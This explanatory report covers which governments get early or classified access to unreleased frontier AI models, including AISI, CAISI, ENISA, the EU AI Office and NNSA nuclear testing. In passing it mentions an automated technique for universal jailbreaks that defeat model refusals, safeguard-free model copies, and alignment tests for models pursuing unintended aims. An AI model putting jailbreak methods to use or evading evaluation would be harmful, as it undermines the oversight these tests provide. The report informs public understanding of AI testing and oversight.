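# Which governments receive early access to unreleased frontier AI models

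## What early access to an unreleased AI model is and which bodies receive it

Companies that build frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability) sometimes let a government examine a new model before releasing it. They began doing this in 2023. Most of these companies are American, and they mostly decide for themselves which governments to approach, how early to do so, and how much to show.

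On 7 April 2026, for example, Anthropic, a developer in San Francisco, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and limited access to approved organisations. Six days later the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its tests of the model. One test was a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had done so.

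*Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (Landauro, 2026) reported on 17 April that the European Commission and Anthropic were discussing the company's models, including cyber security models that were not yet available in the EU. Nearly a month later, Anthropic had still not agreed to give the Commission access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). The Commission therefore had Anthropic's account of the model and whatever British officials, who had their own measurements, chose to publish.

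### From a briefing to a classified test

The least a developer can offer is a confidential briefing, in which its staff tell officials that a model is coming, roughly what it can do and when it will appear. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, got about this much. It was in contact with Anthropic some weeks before the Mythos announcement, according to *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă*, a summary of Politico's reporting by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. The agency's head, Claudia Plattner, said the talks had given it real insight into how the model worked, but the BSI had not run the model. Such a briefing gives officials time to prepare and a chance to ask questions, but they can't check the answers. Job Holzhauer, a spokesman for the Dutch cybersecurity agency, likewise said that without technical details, outsiders could not easily verify how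 much the vulnerabilities Mythos had found mattered.

A written report adds methods and numbers. Developers publish one version of it, the system card. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview covers chemical and biological weapons, autonomy and cyber attack, and gives examples of work where the model fell short of the company's own research scientists. Officials with such a document can see which tests the company ran, compare the scores with those of earlier models and ask about the gaps. But the company chose and marked most of the tests, and the report does not list the tests that nobody ran.

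Officials with ordinary use of a model can ask it their own questions and see its answers or refusals, but not its inner workings. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI, calls this black-box access. It lets testers set problems that the developer has never seen and vary how much text the model can process on each attempt. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt at its simulated networks, and found performance still rising at that limit. A test with a lower limit would have understated the model's ability, and someone who only had the report couldn't rerun it with a higher one. But testers can only try so many prompts, their assumptions shape which ones they pick, and without knowing how a developer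 built a model they may misread why it answered as it did.

Refusals also make testing harder, because when a model declines to help design a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the capability or its safeguards blocked the answer. Some developers therefore supply a reduced-safeguard version, with some or all of the refusals and filters removed. Testers can use it to measure what the model can do, and compare it with the ordinary version to measure how much the safeguards block. It is also a fair guess at what a determined attacker might one day have, because safeguards can fail. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique for generating "universal jailbreaks", inputs that defeat a model's refusals across many requests. The technique worked against the best-defended systems.

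American testing agreements allow for such copies, according to The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*, a second-hand summary of a government press release. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise independent evaluators access to "unmitigated" versions where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues point out that the code does not define what appropriate access means in practice.

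An intermediate checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saves part-way through training. Officials can use it to get some idea of how the model is developing and how fast, while there may still be time for their findings to change the finished product. AISI's 2025 alignment tests, which look for models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, included a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

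A later pair of Mythos tests suggests how much a second copy can add, although both took place around or after the April announcement and so are not evidence about mid-training warnings. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that a newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had captured the 32-step network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It also completed a second AISI simulation, built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the April version had got stuck. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six could be partly luck. Still, the April result alone would have suggested that the model could not complete the second simulation.

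Testing on classified systems comes last, and it lets testers draw on secret knowledge. A civilian chemist can judge whether a model's answer about a weapon sounds plausible, but it may take someone with access to classified files to judge whether the answer is right or reveals something that is not already public. AISI makes a similar argument for having state testers at all, saying that they can build information into their evaluations that other evaluators lack.

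These forms of access can be combined in different ways. A tester may receive an early checkpoint with every safeguard on, or a finished model with none. Access also varies in depth. Hurel and colleagues describe a "grey-box" level, where the tester can see the probabilities behind each word or retrain the model on new examples, and a "white-box" level, which opens up the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and its training data. Their paper covers private evaluators and excludes government regulators, but the same technical levels apply to both. The trade-off they describe also applies to both, since each deeper level allows more rigorous testing but exposes more to theft. This is one reason a developer might brief many governments but give only a few access to the model.

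### Testing, defence and enforcement

A headline that a government "has access" to a model omits the purpose, which may be testing, defence or regulation. Testing access lets a government body measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Defensive access lets an organisation use the model to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems. A regulator wants access to check whether the developer is obeying the law.

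In May 2026 a single offer to the EU mixed all of these together. OpenAI proposed to give European institutions GPT-5.5, a model that AISI had found roughly comparable to Mythos at hacking. Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue* reported that George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, wrote of giving Europe "defensive tools". The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, described the same offer as a way to monitor the model's deployment and address certain security concerns. He could not yet say whether the model would go to the EU's cybersecurity agency, its AI regulator or the Commission's digital department. The choice matters a good deal because a cyber agency patching hospital networks learns little about whether OpenAI assessed its model's risks properly, while the regulator, which could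 examine that assessment, can't patch networks.

Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received Anthropic's Mythos "if needed" once the AI regulator's enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. He was claiming a right to access, whereas OpenAI had given the Commission access to its model voluntarily.

The access that followed still came by the defensive route. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let the cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join Project Glasswing, which gives organisations access to Mythos so that they can repair their systems. When ENISA finally received the model in September, Regnier said the agency was "testing it". He may have meant that ENISA was evaluating the model, or only that it was trying out a new tool.

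### Before release, or only before the public

Pre-release access is also confused with access under a restricted release. Pre-release access means that an outside body uses a model before the developer makes it available to customers. Under a restricted release, the developer provides the model only to customers or partners that it or a government has approved. Mythos has been under restricted release since April 2026, so a government that has received it since then has a model the public lacks, but did not get it early.

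ENISA received Anthropic's Mythos 5 too late to affect the decision to release it, which Anthropic had made months earlier. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported on 10 September that the agency got the model more than three months after Anthropic first signalled that it would. By then Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, but ENISA did not receive that version. AISI, by contrast, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September, according to a government spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

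Open-weight models give a rough measure, at least for hacking, of the head start that early access provides. Their developers publish the weights, so any government can download and test them without permission. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government without early access can therefore study a comparable level of hacking skill on its own machines about half a year late. But it can't study the particular closed model that its banks and ministries may be using, or learn how well that model's safeguards hold. In that half year, attackers may also have had access to a similar model.

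### Four bodies that receive models

AISI is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It has more than 100 technical staff and advertises "priority access to top models" to job applicants. However, it tests models by agreement and has no power to demand access to them.

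Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has had three names. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", as Business Today reported in *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*. By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) and on the centre's own NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its agreements and assessments from before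 that autumn still carry the name CAISI.

Companies also take part in the centre's testing voluntarily. As of May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic were all doing so, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Congress had not given it permanent standing in law. The centre leads the unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on methods and further tests. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, as AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026. By then its staff were reporting informally to a White House office as well as to Commerce. Its mandate also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which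 should interest governments that hope to share its results.

ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, helps defend European systems but does not supervise AI developers, so it too needs a developer's consent for early access. In June, Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that Anthropic had offered the agency access to Mythos and that the two sides then had to settle the terms for "secure access".

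The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and it is the only one of the four bodies that can claim access by right. It had more than 140 staff in June 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. AISI published its Mythos results in April 2026, almost four months before the AI Office's enforcement powers were due to take effect. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that the Commission did not answer when asked at the time whether the office had received the model.

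## 2023 and 2024: promises to Washington and London become signed agreements

On 12 June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The access was meant to help British officials build better evaluations and understand the systems' risks and opportunities.

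"Early" access presumably means access before release, but a company could give British researchers "priority" access to a model that it already sold to everyone else. Sunak gave no dates, named no models and didn't say what would happen if a company backed out. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

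Sunak announced the promise in a speech that was also a pitch for investment. He spent much of it telling technology companies why they should choose Britain, citing its taxes, visas and Google's decision to bring its AI division together there under Demis Hassabis. He also announced £100 million for an expert taskforce, which became AISI that November, and a global summit on AI safety later in the year. The companies were therefore promising access to a government that was courting them and had no plans to regulate them soon.

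Anthropic later appointed Sunak as a senior adviser. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* says he met the company once as prime minister, at a roundtable, though he may have come across it at larger events. It says there was no suggestion that he had made any decision in office in expectation of the job.

### What Washington asked for in 2023

In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from seven American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the eight commitments, none of which is to give any government access to a model before release.

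Two of the eight commitments come close. In the first, the companies agreed to "red-team" their models, which means attacking them to find their flaws, using both their own staff and outsiders. The testing had to cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, the control of physical equipment and a model's ability to copy itself. But the outsiders were to be "independent domain experts" whom the companies could choose, so a company could meet this commitment without involving a government laboratory.

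In the second, the companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, through a forum they would set up or join. Officials could learn a good deal about a model this way, but they wouldn't be able to run it.

In a third commitment, the companies promised to treat the weights of unreleased models as core intellectual property and to limit access to people whose jobs required it. This didn't rule out government testing, because officials can test a model without holding its weights, but it gave a cautious company a reason to keep testers on its own systems.

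The commitments also applied to fewer models than the publicity suggested. Where the July version mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time, which the White House illustrated with GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others. In the September version, the threshold was each company's own most advanced model, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). This mattered for companies behind the frontier, whose next model could be their best yet and still fall outside the July wording.

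Some of the commitments to the White House called for third-party oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, according to the AP report in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

President Biden went further on 30 October 2023, with an executive order that required companies to report to the government. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents emergency powers over American industry. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intention to develop one. The order defined this as a large general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security,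 such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition included models with safeguards against such uses.

Companies had to report three kinds of information "on an ongoing basis":

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected that training from theft or sabotage
- who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response

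Until Commerce set its own technical threshold, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to reach the threshold for a general model.

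This duty applied earlier in a model's development than anything Sunak had announced. A company had to tell Washington about a model it was only planning to train, months before there was anything to test. However, it had to share only information, not the model itself, and the test results were mostly the company's own, as in a system card.

The order did direct federal agencies to work on their own testing. The Energy Department had 270 days to plan tools for measuring whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Department of Homeland Security had to consult AI companies and outside evaluators on the same dangers and report to the president. This work helped prepare for the classified testing that began in 2024. Foreign governments received no information from the reporting requirement unless Washington chose to share it.

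### The Bletchley statement

Sunak's summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and produced two documents. China signed the first, the Bletchley Declaration, along with Britain, the United States, the EU and some two dozen others, according to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*. The second, on testing, came out of a smaller session on the last day, and China was not part of it.

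The participants in that session appear in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which Britain issued as chair:

| Governments | Companies |
|---|---|
| Australia | Amazon Web Services |
| Canada | Anthropic |
| European Union | Google |
| France | Google DeepMind |
| Germany | Inflection AI |
| Italy | Meta |
| Japan | Microsoft |
| Republic of Korea | Mistral AI |
| Singapore | OpenAI |
| United Kingdom | xAI |
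| United States | |

The testing statement lists ten countries and the EU, so well over half of the countries that signed the declaration are missing from it. The ten names on the company list represent nine companies, since Google DeepMind belongs to Google.

The governments at the meeting recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models developed in their own countries. The tests should happen before and after deployment and focus on national security, public safety and serious harm to society. A government could work with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", and would plan to share the results with countries where the developer was going to deploy the model, if it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

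Under that wording, the home government gets the first look. Most of the companies on the list were American, so Washington would be responsible for ensuring that their models were tested. France could claim Mistral, and Britain had an arguable claim to Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Germany, Japan and the other governments could expect to receive results later, if the government holding them thought they were safe to share. Countries where a model was only in use kept their existing responsibility to protect their citizens, but the statement gave them no way to obtain the model.

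The companies did not promise access either. Their leaders agreed that working with governments on testing was important, and the statement made developers responsible for designing and running their own safety tests. Nobody committed to deliver a particular model to a particular institute by a particular date. Even the governments mostly said they would "plan" to do things, or explore them.

In its press release, the UK government kept fairly close to the text, announcing that governments now had a role in seeing that external testing took place and that companies alone would no longer determine whether their models were safe. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, used stronger terms, telling MPs that Britain had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing", according to a UK Parliament transcript.

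The companies may have promised more in private. *Safety first?*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute that studies AI and society, described a commitment made before the summit by Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to give AISI pre-release access to their latest models. Sunak had named the other three in his speech, but not Microsoft. It is unclear from the public documents which companies had promised Britain access, and this became awkward a few months later, when people began asking which of them had broken their word.

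### Most developers hold back

At Bletchley, AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, set a first milestone of having its tests ready for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024. In February 2024 it reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing for potentially harmful capabilities. It had hired 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

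In April, however, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model, Gemini, before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to do so. The Commons committee repeated this account in its report at the end of May, adding "if true" because it had not been able to confirm the story.

The two accounts are compatible. An institute that has tested one unreleased model can fairly report that it has begun pre-deployment testing, even if three other developers have given it nothing. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, issued in May 2024, announced the institute's first detailed results, which covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards and the ability of models to act on their own. These results don't show how much early access the institute had, because they all came from models that were already publicly available.

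Some of the developers' hesitation seems to have been about procedure. The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a second-hand summary of a Financial Times story, reports that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta pressed the institute to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found risks. These questions were reasonable, since a test of uncertain length could delay a launch, and a bad result would put the company in a difficult position even though no rule stopped it from releasing the model. But they can't fully explain why the other companies held back, because Google was asking them too and had reportedly already let the institute test Gemini.

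Google DeepMind, the one developer reported to have given early access, is based in London. That may matter, because it would fit the Bletchley principle that governments look after the testing of models from their own countries. But this is a single case, and Google DeepMind was also one of the three companies Sunak had named in June.

The committee wanted the government to publish which models the institute had tested before release, how it had tested them, what it had found, and whether the developers had made changes as a result or refused to. It also wanted ministers to name any company that had denied access and give the company's reasons. For its article *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, Computer Weekly asked the technology department whether it had tested all the models that companies had agreed to provide. The department did not reply.

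MPs went too far in writing that a refusal would contravene "the reported agreement" at Bletchley. It would not contravene the published text, which contains no promise by a company to give Britain a model. A refusal by OpenAI or Anthropic would seem inconsistent with what Sunak had announced in June 2023, though the company could still point to the word "priority". The case against Meta was even weaker, because it was on neither Sunak's list nor the Ada Lovelace Institute's.

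This is not very surprising, since the promises existed mainly in speeches by the politicians who received them. The committee recommended that the next government be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments fell short. Computer Weekly reported that the government had already accepted, in February 2024, that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced systems. The government said it would consider binding requirements, but still thought it was too early for a law.

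### London and Washington put it in writing

While developers were hesitating, Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding between their governments on 1 April 2024. It took effect immediately. According to the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024), the British and American institutes would align their methods, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test. Donelan's statement to MPs, published by UK Parliament (2024), said the shared approach would also cover the infrastructure and processes behind the tests.

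The two institutes planned to run their joint test on "a publicly accessible model", which, unlike an unreleased one, they could test without the developer's agreement.

Under the memorandum, each government would also share "vital information about the capabilities and risks" of AI models and systems with the other, along with technical research on safety. The announcement does not mention sharing the models themselves, so an institute that wanted to repeat its partner's test on an unreleased model would still have to get the model from the developer.

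Common methods make such an exchange far more useful. A score on a hacking test depends on the tools the testers give the model, how many attempts they allow and what they count as success. If two institutes differ on these points, neither can tell whether a gap between their scores comes from the model or from the test. Once they agree on a method, each can use the other's results almost as if they were its own. They can also divide the work, which matters when a developer allows only a short time for testing before launch.

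In May, Britain and South Korea co-hosted the summit's successor in Seoul, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to assess their models' risks throughout development and use, set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and explain how they would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. Computer Weekly reported that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who was leading an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but said regulation would need to accompany them.

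The Seoul commitments mainly concern what a company does with its own models. They could indirectly give governments more leverage, since outsiders can hold a company to its promise to report on its risks, although an open letter was about the strongest sanction available. In August 2025, for example, 60 British lawmakers used an open letter to accuse Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (Nolan, 2025) reported that PauseAI, an activist group, had published the letter.

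In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic became the first companies to sign agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. Sunak's announcement had been meant to secure similar access for the UK, and both companies were among the three he had named. They could still decline to provide access, but the signed agreements made it much harder to dispute whether they had promised it.

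The British and American institutes then jointly tested two new models before release, first Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. These tests went beyond the April memorandum, which had provided only for a joint exercise on a public model. Looking back on its first year, Britain's AI Safety Institute reported several joint exercises with the US government and described the aim as an "interoperable" capability, meaning that the two teams' work should fit together. The two teams were also drawing up a common classification of risks.

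By the end of 2024, Britain therefore had more access to American models than the Bletchley statement required. Under the statement, the US government would be responsible for testing those models and would pass on the results it considered safe to share. British officials were now testing some of the models themselves before release, alongside American officials. Most of the other governments named at Bletchley had only the plan to share test results.

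President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes, ending its reporting requirement, the only legal duty from this period. Voluntary testing continued. In October 2025 a parliamentarian asked the British government to assess the effect of making pre-deployment tests compulsory. The minister replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025) that AISI tested models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers". By then AISI had tested more than 30 models.

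## 2024 to May 2026: classified testing inside the US government

Anthropic was already working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on the subject of nuclear weapons when it signed its August 2024 agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a civilian body within NIST. The NNSA, the part of the Energy Department that looks after America's nuclear stockpile, tested the company's Claude models in a top secret environment.

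### Why some tests need a classified setting

To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester needs good questions, correct answers and a record of how the model did. All of these can be secret. A well-chosen question reveals which steps in a weapon design are hard, and the correct answers are the design knowledge. Someone trying to build a bomb could use a record of what the model got right to decide which model to use and which of its answers to trust.

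A developer can't do much of this testing by itself, because its staff have no classified files to check answers against. In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic said it ran no nuclear or radiological tests itself and relied on the NNSA for them. It does test for biological risks, with outside contractors, and publishes many of the scores.

American law also treats nuclear weapons knowledge differently from most other secrets. Information is usually secret because an official has decided to classify it, but under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, among other things, is "restricted data" unless the government has declassified it. The government has long read this as including work by private citizens who never saw a classified document, although the courts have not settled the point. On that reading, a model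 that correctly worked out part of a weapon design from public sources could be producing restricted data.

### From testing Claude to a nuclear classifier

The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic's later system card dates the formal partnership to February, so the two sides probably reached an agreement a couple of months before testing began. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government use. It believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

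The pilot was to run until February 2025, which gave the NNSA time to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. It let the government test the models in a way that nobody else could, but doesn't seem to have provided early access to either, because Anthropic had already released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June.

Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA found. The main public product of the work was a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. It labels nuclear-related conversations with Claude as worrying or harmless. Anthropic announced it on 21 August 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported.

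After a year of testing, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it, and they used it to build the classifier. Checking the classifier was harder, Anthropic explained, because the NNSA had to protect classified information and the company had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels for these prompts, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

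In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were right overall. These figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons, which would leave about 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. With no false alarms in 80 tries, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%. Even a rate of 1% might be a nuisance, because most real conversations about nuclear subjects are presumably harmless, so false alarms could easily outnumber correct detections.

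Anthropic saw some false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic. When the Middle East was in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who were deliberately sending dangerous prompts and didn't know it was running. Anthropic said the classifier was working well but gave no error rates for real traffic.

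Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks Anthropic's promise is partly "security theater". She argues in the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* that a language model is only as good as its training data, and that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. She may be right that Claude has no secrets to give away, but the classifier could still be of some use against a person who wants help assembling and understanding public material, which is a more likely danger than a model that has read classified files.

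The NNSA probably has a good idea of who is right, since it spent a year questioning Claude about this. But the agency would find it hard to tell anyone. If it announced that one model lacked dangerous knowledge, people would take its silence about the next model as a sign of danger.

Other developers may learn somewhat more than the public. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies, so that those companies could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. According to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the forum releases its own nuclear work only after experts have reviewed it.

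### Washington divides up the testing

In October 2024 a White House national security memorandum assigned the testing of frontier models to particular agencies. The US AI Safety Institute became the developers' main point of contact, and its unclassified tests before release were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act on their own. The memorandum excluded nuclear risk from the institute's work. The NNSA would lead nuclear testing for the whole government, as the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) confirmed. The National Security Agency was to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities.

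All of this remained voluntary for the companies, but the agencies had deadlines. The NNSA had 120 days to work towards a system for testing models quickly. It then had to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it at the right level of classification.

Classified tests for chemical and biological weapons were further behind. The memorandum gave agencies 210 days to agree on a roadmap and the Energy Department 270 days to set up a pilot project. It also asked for safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. A foreign government that hears about a classified American laboratory studying how AI might help make a pathogen can't easily tell what the work is for.

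On 20 November 2024 the institute set up a group to coordinate these agencies, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members, alongside the institute as chair:

- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency
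- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

The members would lend the taskforce their experts and equipment, and work together to develop new tests and assess models. The subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, conventional military capabilities, hacking and critical infrastructure. The institute announced the taskforce as the United States prepared to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, but all the taskforce's members were American.

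When Axios reported on the NNSA pilot that month, it was unclear whether such partnerships would survive the change of president, but they did. The institute, renamed CAISI, stayed in charge of TRAINS, which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release and do related research. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach, which had put rapid innovation first to beat China. A day before the announcement, reports said the administration was considering an executive order on testing. The president signed the order in June.

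NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also says CAISI had renegotiated its "previously announced partnerships" to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. It does not name the companies, but MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies them as OpenAI and Anthropic, the two that had signed in August 2024. NIST did not explain how the terms changed.

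The announcement calls the companies "leading U.S. AI labs", so the US government evidently saw Google DeepMind as part of an American company, whatever claim Britain had to it under the Bletchley statement.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that the developers had still not released. It is unclear how many took place before release, since the agreements also cover tests after release and other research. Most presumably involved OpenAI or Anthropic, the only companies with announced agreements until that day. CAISI had also examined DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and judged it worse on accuracy, security and cost, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The count may or may not include that assessment.

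NIST said that developers "frequently" gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW reported that the models "will be tested" in such environments, but NIST's wording would be accurate even if CAISI never ran a classified test on some of them.

NIST said that, in addition to their safety purpose, the agreements would help the government understand AI capabilities and the state of international competition. A company that hands over an unreleased model is therefore showing officials how far ahead of China it is, which it may well be happy to do. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the agreements and argued that the federal government should lead the testing of frontier models.

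Within a week the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported on 11 May that the old link first produced an error message and later redirected to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. TNW's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that CAISI's site did not give details of the testing arrangement at that point either. NIST's site carries the announcement, so its removal from the Commerce site is weak evidence that anyone reconsidered the agreements.

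### What happens to a model in a classified test

No agency has fully described such a test publicly. The outline below combines the 2024 memorandum, NIST's announcement and what Anthropic has published about the NNSA. The memorandum shows what the Biden administration told agencies to do, but they may not have done all of it or may have changed their practices since.

The developer first has to get the model onto a government-approved system. For an ordinary test, officials can send prompts to the company's servers over the internet. Those servers aren't allowed to hold classified prompts, so for classified tests a copy of the model has to run inside the secure environment. The memorandum told the Energy Department to prepare the technical and legal means of moving companies' models into its facilities quickly and safely. Amazon Web Services helped with the preparation in Anthropic's case,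 but it isn't public who hosted the copy or who controlled its weights, which are a developer's most valuable asset.

The testers must have clearance for the information they use. NNSA staff handle nuclear questions, probably with scientists from the national laboratories. NIST said evaluators from across the government could take part in CAISI's evaluations. It is not public whether any of a developer's employees have clearance to watch a classified test.

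Under the memorandum, testing includes automated sets of questions, which testers can rerun on each new model, and manual probing by experts. Testers examine the model as the developer supplied it and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make it more dangerous. Testing the model after extra training gives some idea of what a hostile government could do with stolen weights.

The time available for testing may be short. In 2025, CAISI had a one-week window to test Claude Opus 4.5 on biological threats and spent at least two or three days of it testing. It examined whether the model could suggest accurate laboratory procedures and generate new ideas for threats. Anthropic's system card does not specify whether any of the testing was classified, or report CAISI's results separately.

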